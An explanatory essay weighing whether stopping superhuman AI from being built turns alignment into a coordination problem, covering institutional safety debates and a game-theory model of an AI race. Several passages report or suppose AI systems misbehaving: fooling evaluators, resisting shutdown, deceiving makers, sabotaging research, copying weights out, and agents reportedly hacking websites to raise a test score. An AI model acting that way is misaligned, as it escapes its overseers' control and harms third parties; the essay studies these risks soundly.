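# Whether Preventing Superhuman AI from Being Built Turns Alignment into a Coordination Problem

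## What the question asks

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. Much of it is engineering, in which researchers adjust how a system learns, test it and monitor what it does. Other people in the field look first to institutions, meaning the laws, companies, inspectors and working habits that surround the technology. Sceptics object that no institution could restrain an AI system smarter than the institution's staff. One reply is that institutions would never have to restrain such a system because they can prevent it from being built. If that is right, safety depends on rivals, some of them hostile to one another, all declining to build something that each might profit from. People disagree about whether that is an improvement.

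### Agents, alignment and institutions

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and foreign experts, defines an AI agent as a system that needs little human help to plan a task, work through its steps, use tools and act on its surroundings. For example, a program is an agent if it receives a description of a software fault, chooses for itself which files to read, and returns a tested repair some hours later. A superhuman agent would pursue goals on its own and outperform people at nearly all the thinking those goals need, which might include planning, programming, persuasion and predicting an opponent's moves. The philosopher Carlsmith sets a slightly higher bar for "superintelligent" AI in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, where it must be far better than any human expert at almost every mental task. The lower bar is enough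 here because an agent trying to escape supervision would only have to out-think its supervisors.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers, or people generally, want it to pursue. Makers cannot write the goal in directly. A modern AI model consists of a vast set of numbers, its weights, and training repeatedly adjusts them until the model's outputs score well. It is hard to tell what goal the model has learned in the process. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. The score may be a poor measure of the real goal. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct without making the answers any more correct. The model may also learn the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always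 in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

In a game, such an error means a missed coin. Carlsmith worries that far more capable agents with quite different mistaken goals could all have reason to resist shutdown, deceive their makers and gather resources, because power helps with almost any goal. If enough of them did so and people failed to correct it, the agents would end up with most of the power in the world, an outcome he and others call loss of control.

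Sociotechnical safety is the view that an AI system's safety depends on the people, organisations, incentives and laws around it as well as on the system itself. The view comes from the study of industrial disasters. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, start from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the seal could fail, but the way the organisation worked obscured the warning. A better seal would have saved that flight, but the same organisational habits could still have obscured warnings about other faults. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies this reasoning to AI and argues that a model can be reliable in tests and still be part of an unsafe arrangement of people and machines.

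The disasters in this literature involved the shuttle, the Boeing 737 MAX and the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed hospital patients in the 1980s. None of these machines was working against its supervisors, which matters for the sceptics' objection. Kroll and colleagues decline to discuss dangers from hypothetical future AI, which they think distract from how harm arises in real systems. Their evidence that institutions matter is strong, but it does not cover a machine that could anticipate an inspection and prepare for it.

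### Training and release

A company trains a model, usually has its own staff use it, and only later releases it to customers, if at all. For most products, the safety check belongs just before the sale. Crash tests protect a car's future passengers, and the car endangers nobody while it sits unsold in a warehouse.

An unreleased AI model can endanger people, as the evaluation group METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Thieves can copy the weights and use the model as they like. Employees can misuse it in secret. The model itself, if it has acquired goals nobody intended, can act on them inside the company, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers, possibly while still in training. Events in 2026 made this last danger less hypothetical. Econlife's *When AI Meets the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) recounts that in April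 Claude Mythos, an unreleased model from the AI company Anthropic, worked out by itself how to exploit security flaws in popular software, and that in July agents from its rival OpenAI broke into several companies' websites without human approval, reportedly to raise their score on a cybersecurity test.

A model can also speed up the research that leads to its successor. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use the term "internal deployment" for using an AI system only within the organisation that made it. Such systems often run with fewer safeguards than the public versions and with wider permissions, including the ability to write experimental code and launch training runs. Anthropic's chief executive had by then reported that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as upstream of release, because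 what a company does with its best model today shapes which models it can offer later, and when. Even without customers, this process could, if taken far enough, become recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

Of the two decisions, the build decision (whether to train a system at all) comes first and is harder for a company to undo. METR points out that withdrawing a model from the public ends public misuse, and that stopping internal use ends the harm from that use, but that a trained model can still be stolen as long as a copy exists.

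However, a regulator deciding whether a system may be built would have weaker evidence than one deciding whether it may be released, because testers can only examine a model that exists. The World Internet Conference recommends that where harm would be widespread and hard to reverse, developers test for dangerous abilities before deployment and keep the means of shutting the system down. Anyone who wants to stop a dangerous system from being trained has to predict its abilities from smaller models and the size of the planned training run, and will sometimes overestimate or underestimate them. METR asks companies to make such forecasts and to avoid developing models that their safeguards could not handle.

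### What a coordination problem is

In a coordination problem, what each party gets depends on what the others do, and all of them would prefer a result that none can bring about alone. Overfishing is a common example. Suppose ten boats share a lake, and each could take an extra 50 tonnes of fish this year. Every extra 50 tonnes leaves 100 tonnes fewer to catch next year, a loss that the ten boats share equally. A boat that takes more gains 50 tonnes and loses 10, for a net gain of 40. If all ten do it, each gains 50 and loses 100. Every skipper knows how to catch less fish but has no assurance that the other nine will do the same.

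AI developers face a version of this. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, imagines a developer who can make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, that is about 8,000 expected deaths. The developer gets the profit but bears only their own one-in-a-million risk of dying, and the rest of the danger falls on others. A careful developer, meanwhile, pays for safety that benefits everyone, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that developers will spend too little on safety even when all of them recognise its value.

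The lake is in some ways an easier case than AI. One greedy boat among ten leaves each of the others 10 tonnes worse off, and the fish can recover. If a single misaligned superhuman agent could do irreparable harm, nine cautious developers out of ten would not be enough. Boats are also easier to observe than training runs, which happen inside buildings full of computers, so verification (checking that others are keeping an agreement) is a problem in its own right. The lake may be harder in another respect. The greedy boat does better whatever the others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but a developer who fears the technology may not want to build it once sure that nobody else will, as in the stag hunt.

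### The argument

With these terms in place, the reply to the sceptics runs as follows.

1. People run institutions. A law, a safety board or an inspectorate works only through what its staff notice, decide and enforce.
2. A superhuman agent could outwit people, including those staff, if its goals set it against them.
3. Institutions must therefore act before such an agent exists, at the build decision.
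4. Several parties can build one, among them rival companies and rival states.
5. Safety therefore requires all of these parties to hold back for as long as building stays dangerous.

The conclusion calls for collective restraint, in which every party able to build a dangerous system holds back, whether through agreement, law, fear or shared judgement. This is demanding, and each premise behind it has a weak point.

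People run institutions today, but they may come to rely on substantial help from AI. Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, hopes that future AI systems will assist with monitoring, forecasting and enforcement. A superhuman agent would then face people with capable AI assistants, and the outcome would be less obvious. But the assistants would have to be trustworthy, which requires some success with alignment. That success would also weaken the second premise, because supervisors don't need to contain an agent that wants what they want.

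The number of parties that can build such an agent changes with the price of computing. If only one can, its own caution or its government's orders might be enough to prevent the agent from being built. If several can, a careful developer can do little alone. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, notes that a company in the lead can slow down to work on safety, but only for as long as its lead lasts. A company that drops out altogether leaves the others to run the same risks. He also sees a source of leverage in frontier AI's dependence on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which means that governments could, for now, watch the possible builders.

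Most of the disagreement is about the phrase "for as long as building stays dangerous". Carlsmith describes each developer as having a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful system it could build safely. Safety research extends the range, and restraint keeps the frontier inside it. On this account, restraint can end once the range includes superhuman agents, and how soon that happens depends on the engineering that the argument seemed to set aside. Safety research also depends on restraint. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that much of this research consists of measuring danger, which is far less useful if nobody is able to stop when the danger is high. In a separate essay, Casper, Kwon's co-author, set a stricter condition, under which the period of acute danger ends only with an arrangement that is exclusive, benevolent,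 stable and successful at alignment. He expected establishing one to be very hard, and largely a problem of governance.

### Three possible verdicts

One view is that using institutions to control the decision to build superhuman AI, rather than the AI itself, answers the sceptics, who doubted that people could restrain a superhuman agent. People would only have to restrain other people, which courts, regulators and treaties already do with varying success. For this to work, institutions must be able to recognise a dangerous project before it is finished, and their rules must bind every party capable of one, including foreign governments. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about regulation within a country, since getting competitors to do together what none will do alone is a large part of what states are for. He finds the international case much harder, because no body has the authority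 over governments that a government has over companies. The restraint must also last. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a 2023 American order that made companies share safety details of powerful models with the government, and that lapsed with a change of administration.

The reply may instead concede the case for a halt, which means stopping the development of more capable AI, either permanently or until some stated condition is met. If institutions can keep people safe from superhuman agents only by making sure there are none, then defenders of institutions have arrived at the policy many of the sceptics wanted. This reading holds only if nothing milder would work. It fails if a slowdown, in which development continues at a limited rate, gives safety research enough time, or if developers can keep improving systems that are not superhuman agents. Carlsmith counts never building superintelligent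 agents as one way to avoid the alignment problem, and he thinks we could, in principle, still get most of the benefits by other means, such as narrower AI systems. Someone could also accept that the reply amounts to a halt but reject the halt because it would do more harm than good. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and calculates that for people now alive even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

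The remaining possibility is that the reply moves the difficulty from engineers, who had to align a superhuman agent, to diplomats, legislators and executives, who have to keep every rival from building one. Their task may be no easier. Krueger, in a profile on the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* page, calls the problem "an unprecedented global coordination challenge" in which technical research is unlikely to be decisive. The difficulty has merely moved if collective restraint is about as hard as alignment, or if restraint only buys time and alignment is still unsolved when that time runs out. If restraint is much easier than alignment and lasts long enough for the research to succeed, the change is worthwhile and the sceptics' objection fails.

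All three verdicts depend on what companies and governments do when they would lose something by holding back. That is an empirical question, so the way to test the verdicts is to look at cases in which people have tried to hold back.

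## The dispute over whether institutions can make superhuman AI safe

In March 2025 the AI researcher Stephen Casper published an essay, *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, and posted copies on two forums used by AI safety researchers. He thought many of his colleagues were working on the wrong problem, and several of them replied in the comments. Casper strongly defends institutions. He assumes that powerful AI may well arrive and spread, and asks what would protect people then, so his defence does not depend on preventing superhuman AI from being built.

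### Casper's argument

Casper reasons that if AI transforms the world and humanity survives, either one coalition will monopolise the technology or it will spread. He thinks a monopoly is unlikely, since global power is hard to overthrow and no country came to dominate the world even when nuclear weapons were new. He therefore expects AI to spread, as earlier technologies did. Once it does, some developers of the most advanced systems will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless.

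Casper defines alignment as getting an AI system to serve its operators' goals, so it gives no protection against malicious operators, whom an aligned system would reliably help to do harm. Alignment would be enough for safety only if the people in control were dependably responsible and the combined effects of many systems could not cause a catastrophe, and Casper doubts both conditions. He compares AI to nuclear technology, where engineers have nearly solved what he calls the technical "nuclear alignment" problem. Reactors reliably produce power and warheads would reliably destroy cities, but the danger of nuclear war persists for institutional reasons.

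This is what Casper means when he says that safety is not a property of a model, an idea he takes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who is trying to break into a company and asks an AI model to write a persuasive email to an employee. A marketing department might make the same request. The model has no information about which of them it is serving, so examining the model cannot show whether the email will do harm.

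Casper also argues that AI companies benefit when people treat safety as a technical matter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind acknowledge that AI could be catastrophic, but they mostly describe the danger as an alignment problem. Solving that problem could bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival the democratic governments that might otherwise check them. Describing the danger this way also leads the public to fear the AI rather than the companies. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a harsher charge in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that executives who warn of extinction cast themselves as reluctant guardians, and that each of them then justifies speed by pointing to less careful rivals.

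This is a reason to be suspicious of the companies, but it can't show that misalignment is not dangerous. The suspicion also applies more to the companies than to the sceptics, because a company gains if the public believes that alignment is hard and that the company will manage it, but gains nothing if the public believes that nobody should build a superhuman agent.

Casper's priorities are more capable government, more transparency and accountability, and better preparation for disasters. He considers these more pressing than working out what kind of AI systems to develop, so his essay barely discusses whether to build superhuman AI, though the question came up in the replies.

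### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied that few people held the belief Casper was attacking. He wrote that alignment researchers talk about governance and competitive races all the time, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a centre of technical alignment work, had switched to governance. He agreed that alignment is not sufficient for safety but disputed that people could do without it.

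Byrnes argued that without alignment, people will eventually have a recipe for making ever more powerful agents that do not care whether humans live or die. More and more people will follow the recipe because it will be very profitable, much as slave labour is profitable until the slaves revolt. Laws against malicious operators would not help much, because these operators mean no harm but cannot control what they have made.

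Byrnes then wrote that avoiding extinction requires either that (A) nobody ever builds superintelligence, or that (B) researchers work out adequate safety practices and (C) everyone concerned follows them. He thought all three were very hard. The second route therefore requires two very hard things, while the first requires one. If, for illustration, each had an independent one-in-three chance, the first route would succeed one time in three and the second one time in nine.

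The chances are probably not independent, as one of Byrnes's own examples suggests. Virus laboratories work at one of four levels of precaution, and he complained that a laboratory in Wuhan was still studying potential pandemic viruses at the second-lowest. He wanted one group to make strict precautions cheap and easy to use, another to press laboratories to adopt them, and a third to argue against doing the research at all under present conditions. Laboratories are easier to persuade when the precautions are cheaper. In the same way, better alignment methods would make developers more likely to comply, since complying would be less of a burden. But they would do little to persuade a developer never to build superhuman AI, because the developer would still have to give up the whole product.

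Institutions are needed whether the goal is to prevent superhuman AI or to build it safely, because every capable developer must either abstain or follow safety practices. In principle, institutions alone could get developers to abstain, but they can't make superhuman AI safe until engineers have found safety practices that work.

Casper replied that people are more likely than not already good enough at alignment. He doubted that a catastrophe would start with developers following the best safety practices of their day. He added that progress in alignment brings powerful AI sooner and makes misuse more dangerous. Byrnes called this a coherent but separate position, and said he expected future AI to be much harder to align than today's.

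So Casper's case for putting institutions first depends on the technical question of whether present methods would work on a superhuman agent. If they would, the remaining dangers come from people, and institutions are the right tool. If not, the nuclear comparison fails in the most important respect, because a warhead, unlike such an agent, has no goals of its own. Another commenter objected on this ground, saying Casper had left out the danger the field was founded to tackle.

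Other readers questioned the word "neverending". One argued that the institutional struggle could last a few decades at most, because systems far more competent than people would either help solve coordination problems or, if nobody could control them, end human involvement. Casper answered that people can easily use such views to justify harmful actions. Another reader thought Casper's outlook was probably right, particularly for anyone who believes that survival depends on a "longish pause" in research that might lead to recursive self-improvement. A long pause would require the vigilance Casper described, though he had not proposed one.

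### The arguments of 2023

Much of this was familiar from Lazar and Nelson's *AI safety on whose terms?* (July 2023), which had called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson had been acting head of the White House science office. They wrote as large AI companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products, and as the British government was putting £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) summarises their concerns as the accountability of AI companies, the governance of a potentially transformative technology, and attention to the values of many groups.

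Lazar helped to organise a meeting at Stanford that November to develop the approach. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports that the speakers discussed who takes part in setting a model's rules, how to measure its social effects and how much companies disclose. In one project, researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a language model. The model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on rules from Anthropic's staff, and showed slightly less bias. Many people at the meeting felt that training on people's ratings of a model's answers comes too late in development. Valenzuela and Harding mention nobody who suggested leaving a model unbuilt. The participants were trying to give more people a say over systems that somebody could still direct.

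A month later Krueger did raise the possibility, in the talk where he imagined the developer with a billion dollars to gain. He said that if everybody woke up tomorrow a thousand times smarter, many would start exploiting weaknesses in laws and customs that they now overlook. AI that faithfully served every user might have a similar effect, and AI that faithfully served its developer would concentrate power in very few hands.

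Krueger also argued that partial success at alignment can be worse than failure, an idea he called the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it does nothing useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes worth selling before it becomes trustworthy. Competition makes it harder to be careful at this stage, because an organisation that spends weeks discussing an AI's results before acting on them competes with one that lets the AI act on them in milliseconds.

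Krueger concluded that we might have to "forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time" and should start preparing. He compared the problem with climate change, where roughly 40 years of scientific consensus had achieved far too little, and noted that AI safety did not even have a consensus. He meant this as a reason to hurry, but it is also evidence against his remedy, because it suggests that agreement about the danger of AI would not be enough to produce restraint.

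### Critics who would leave some systems unbuilt

By 2025 other researchers with sociotechnical concerns were arguing openly against building certain systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), who all worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made one such argument in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They sorted agents into five levels by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the surrounding program does next. At the next three levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, then how to use its tools, and then which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, which Mitchell and colleagues call fully autonomous, the model writes and runs new code.

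Mitchell and colleagues then took 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and fairness, and asked how each would fare as a system gained autonomy. Some benefits grew, such as the amount of help a user gets, but so did the risks to safety, security and privacy. Their reasoning about security shows why they object to the top level of autonomy in particular. Below that level, developers control what code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can open breaches that developers never anticipated. The researchers found no clear benefit of full autonomy to offset this risk, and they preferred agents that leave people some control.

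They also drew on a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the mistake. This supports keeping people in charge of grave decisions. However, the computers in 1980 were only faulty, while a superhuman agent might be able to mislead the people doing the checking.

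Their proposal is less about whether to build superhuman AI than the title suggests. The five levels mostly describe the software around a model, so a company could move an agent from the fourth level to the fifth by letting it run its own code, without training a new model. Mitchell and colleagues also don't oppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all mental work, but they say that if developers build it, people should always keep some control. Their rule would permit a superhuman system that people could control and might forbid a modest coding agent. The internal systems that already write experimental code and launch training runs come at least close to breaking the rule.

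In *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety* (2025), Yulu Pi of the University of Warwick criticises AI safety researchers for treating AGI as inevitable and asks whether it is desirable at all. Pi also asks whether society would have any means of stopping AGI if the public decided it was undesirable. Pi points to nuclear weapons and human embryo research, where treaties and ethical rules limited research as well as use. O'Sullivan agrees that once people accept AGI as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it.

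Neither has to believe that a superhuman agent would escape control. Pi's concerns about public consent and corporate power would apply even to a perfectly obedient system, and O'Sullivan regards superintelligence as largely theoretical. Opponents of building superhuman AI thus include people with concerns other than misalignment, and they would disagree about when to drop their opposition. Someone who fears only misalignment could accept a superhuman agent once researchers had solved alignment, but that would give no reason to accept one to someone who objects to a few companies holding so much power.

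### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that a superhuman agent could outwit everyone around it. They call AI "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, meaning it may transform society over decades while people remain in control. They argue that the important quality is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have always gained by using tools. An AI system's opponents would therefore be people with AI systems of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to far outperform such opponents at few real-world tasks, and they predict that forecasting elections and persuading people to act against their own interests will not be among them.

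Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the sceptics that AI systems will become more capable. The sceptics doubt that anyone can stop a highly capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on what it will do with that power. Narayanan and Kapoor want to deny it the power, and they recommend audits, monitoring, access only to what a task requires, and automatic cut-offs when a system passes a set limit. They also expect people to reject dangerous agents out of ordinary caution. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

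That works for a robot that steals while its owners are watching, but a more capable agent might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They treat it as an engineering problem in which defenders have an advantage, because they can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to look for deception. Their optimism therefore depends on technical research, as Byrnes's hopes do. They also hold that risks come mainly from deployment, not development. The OpenAI agents that broke into companies' websites in July 2026, apparently to improve a test score, are awkward for that view, since testing is supposed to weed out such behavior.

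Their premise leads them to oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or export controls. They argue that knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that if everyone depended on a few permitted models, a flaw in one of them would affect many users. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For instance, they would counter AI-written scam emails by improving email filters and training staff instead of restricting the models.

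Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if they are wrong, some of the measures they favour, such as releasing models openly and dividing authority among several regulators, might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and nonproliferation might help to contain one. They still advise governments to pursue their preferred measures, but cautiously, and to be ready to change course.

A government can change course only if it has some warning. In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) described the framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and explained why he was not very worried about recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the pair's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. The group expects a profound jump in capabilities.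 If it is right, governments that waited for evidence of a discontinuity could have very little time to act on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their policy of resilience in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They called nonproliferation "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint. They argued that nuclear controls could at least rely on the difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium, while AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. Since freely downloadable models trail the best ones by months, restrictions would delay the spread of capabilities by a few months at most, and a longer delay would require increasingly intrusive powers over research. They admitted that resilience is also difficult because it requires many public bodies to work together, which the American government has been bad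 at.

This later argument concerns criminals and hostile states misusing models that already exist, where one leaked copy can defeat the restriction. Preventing the first superhuman agent from being trained is different, because there is no copy to leak and each developer would need a great deal of computing power, which Carlsmith thinks governments could monitor. But the point about widespread knowledge still applies, because as more parties learn how to build such an agent, more of them have to abstain.

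### Whether prevention answers the sceptics

The sceptics might be claiming that institutions can do nothing about a superhuman agent, or only that institutions cannot make one safe. Successful prevention would disprove the first claim but not the second. Anyone who relies on prevention alone has more or less accepted the second claim, since a society able to make the agent safe would have much less reason to forbid it.

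Institutions could probably still reduce the danger after a hostile agent existed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers measures for extreme cases, including an AI that manipulates people. In many accounts of an AI takeover, the AI uses a dangerous technology such as an engineered virus, so governments could monitor the equipment needed to make one. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar safeguards against human terrorists, so governments could adopt them without first settling the argument about superintelligence. Such measures would not change the agent's goals, but they would give it fewer ways to act on them.

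Whether institutions can make a superhuman agent safe depends on what methods engineers can give them to enforce. Aviation regulators make flying safer by requiring manufacturers and airlines to use methods that work, but somebody had to discover those methods first. In Byrnes's terms, a regulator can supply C but not B. The sceptics are right about any period in which nobody knows how to align a superhuman agent, and Casper disagrees with them largely about whether we are in such a period.

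During such a period, abstaining from building superhuman AI is a safety measure for people. Specialists in workplace safety rank removing a hazard above every way of guarding against it, and a factory that gives up a toxic solvent is taking a safety measure. Casper's own principle supports the same conclusion. If safety is a property of the whole system of people and machines, a system without the dangerous machine can be safe, though a developer, unlike a factory owner, cannot remove the danger alone.

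Abstaining from building a superhuman agent is only a substitute for making it safe. If someone built the agent anyway, people would have to rely on whatever alignment methods existed by then, and the delay would have helped only if researchers had used it to improve those methods. Byrnes's laboratory example allows for such research, since one group keeps improving the precautions while another argues against doing the laboratory work at all.

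## A race between two countries worked out as a game

Holding back protects a country only if its rivals hold back too, so each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. It reduces a situation to a few players, their options, and numbers called payoffs that show how much each player values each result. In the simplest version of the AI race, two countries each decide whether to race to build a superhuman agent or hold back.

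### Two games that look alike from outside

Each country has four possible payoffs, which game theorists call R (reward) when both countries hold back, T (temptation) when it races alone, P (punishment) when both race, and S (the sucker's payoff) when it holds back alone.

In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that a philosophy teacher posted in August 2026, gives building nuclear weapons as an example. Suppose an arsenal costs 1 to build, and a country that has one can take 2 from a rival that has none. A country then gets T = 1 if only it builds, R = 0 if neither builds, P = −1 if both build, and S = −2 if only its rival builds. Building leaves a country better off by 1 whatever its rival does, so both build and end up with −1, although they could have had 0.

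In a stag hunt, the first two payoffs swap places, so that R > T > P > S. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter does best by going after the stag if he expects the other to help, and by catching a rabbit otherwise.

An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither country could do better by changing only its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both countries to race. In the stag hunt, both racing and both holding back are equilibria. A treaty in a prisoner's dilemma has to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing cheats, while in a stag hunt it only has to convince each country that the other will comply.

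Both games can end with everyone racing, so the fact that countries are racing is no evidence that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has argued for years that the AI race may not be a prisoner's dilemma. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she concedes that the people involved are going fast and say they are racing, but denies that going fast clearly serves even their selfish interests.

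Other analysts start from the prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, models the United States and China this way. In the model, cooperation gives the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Which game applies depends on the payoffs, which depend heavily on how dangerous each side thinks the technology is.

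### How belief about the risk changes the game

Carlsmith, building on Grace's work, imagines a country that believes the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if it builds a superhuman agent first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. He does not put values on the futures in which people survive, but he ranks the one where neither rushes between the other two. For illustration, suppose the country values extinction at 0, a world order it leads at 100, one its rival leads at 60, and a shared one at 80. If both race, each has an equal chance of being first.

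If both countries hold back, each has a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 80, so R is 72. If a country races alone, it has a 50 per cent chance of a future worth 100, so T is 50. If it holds back alone, it has a 40 per cent chance of a future worth 60, so S is 24. If both race, each gets the average of 50 and 24, so P is 37. Since R > T > P > S, the game is a stag hunt.

A country with the same values might instead believe the risk is only 2 per cent if either country rushes and 1 per cent if neither does.

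| Result | Country that fears the risk | Country that doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (R) | 72 | 79.2 |
| It races alone (T) | 50 | 98 |
| Both race (P) | 37 | 78.4 |
| It holds back alone (S) | 24 | 58.8 |

The doubting country is in a prisoner's dilemma. It wants the same things as the fearful one and reasons equally well, but it should race whatever its rival does. It also gains little from a treaty, since it values both countries holding back only 0.8 more than both racing. A country that saw no risk would value the two results equally, at 80, and would have no reason to sign. Carlsmith considers such players worse than those in either game, because they race regardless and do not even want everyone to slow down.

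If a fearful country faces a doubting one, the doubter races, and the fearful country's best reply is to race too, which gives it a payoff of 37 instead of 24. So one sceptical government is enough to start a race. When both countries are fearful, with these payoffs, each does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a 37 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. That threshold is fairly low, but a government convinced that its rival will cheat will still race. Carlsmith warns that such distrust can be self-fulfilling, since each side's preparations to race confirm the other's suspicions.

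The result depends little on the value given to the rival's order. If the shared order is always valued halfway between the other two, the fearful country stays in a stag hunt unless it values the rival's order below about 11, a value that makes defeat nearly as bad as extinction. Some people may feel that way about living under a hostile dictatorship, and for them the race would be a prisoner's dilemma even at a 50 per cent risk.

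The outlook is more hopeful if two rushed projects are more dangerous than one, since either could go wrong. If both countries racing raised the risk of extinction to 80 per cent, that outcome would be worth only 16 to each. A country would then do better to hold back even if its rival raced, so it would not need to trust its rival to hold back too.

### How high the risk has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* turns this into a formula. It responds to Hunter Ash, who had written that AI is unlike nuclear weapons because building it and firing it are the same act. A country can keep missiles in reserve to retaliate, but if it has held back from building AI, it can't retaliate when its rival succeeds. Ash concluded that deterrence would fail unless the chance of disaster were "well north of 50%".

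Let q be the chance that whoever builds first loses control, W the gain from winning with an AI that stays under control, and D the size of the loss in a disaster. Losing to the rival costs W, since the winner takes what the loser gives up. The four payoffs are:

- R = 0, because nothing changes if neither side builds.
- T = (1 − q)W − qD, because a country that builds alone either wins or causes a disaster.
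- P = −qD, because with even chances the prospects of winning and losing cancel out, leaving only the disaster.
- S = −(1 − q)W − qD, because the rival either wins or causes a disaster.

Restraint can sustain itself if R is greater than T, that is, if 0 > (1 − q)W − qD. Adding q(W + D) to both sides gives q(W + D) > W, so

q > W / (W + D).

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the essay puts the threshold at 1 per cent. Ash's figure of 50 per cent would be right only if a disaster were no worse than winning is good.

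The same payoffs show why fear of disaster does not stop a race that has already begun. P exceeds S by (1 − q)W, which does not contain D. If the rival is going to build anyway, joining in does not change the danger of disaster, so a country prefers a chance of winning however terrible the disaster would be.

The paper is right that the threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose, because the threshold concerns a country whose rival is holding back. But the worse losing would be, the more a country must trust its rival before it holds back itself. Suppose q is 20 per cent and a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a 44 per cent chance that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, it needs to be 62 per cent confident. Ash's worry does not turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's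 dilemma, but it makes the good equilibrium harder to reach.

The model assumes that both sides have the same chance of being first, estimate the risk and the stakes in the same way, and choose only once. It also assumes that racing is no more dangerous than building alone, and that the first superhuman agent defeats or prevents any later one, so only the winner's mistakes matter. Finally, it assumes that if neither side builds, no danger remains and nothing is lost by waiting.

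That last assumption favours restraint. In the earlier illustration, a country that starts from the shared order, worth 80, gains 20 by winning and loses 80 in an extinction, so the formula gives a threshold of 20 per cent. But Carlsmith allows for a 10 per cent risk even when nobody rushes. In that case, restraint sustains itself only if the risk when one country races alone is more than 28 per cent.

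In the comments, one reader also objected that winning might be better than a disaster is bad, at least to someone who thinks the winner could shape the use of vast resources across the universe. If winning were four times as good as a disaster is bad, the threshold would be 80 per cent. The reader doubted that governments reason this way, but suggested that leaders might have a more personal motive, because a superhuman agent built soon could save them from dying of old age. The author replied that most officials are not thinking about life extension, and the reader answered that they will start at about the time they take extinction seriously. Bostrom's calculation for people now alive rests on a similar hope of longer life.

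The same reader thought that most rivals share most of our values and would be unlikely to destroy us after winning. This would make it less risky to hold back first, but if the danger were very low, both sides would prefer racing to restraint. In reply to another reader, the author agreed that dropping the assumption about the winner's mistakes would strengthen the case for restraint. If the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, a country should hold back at high levels of risk whatever its rival does.

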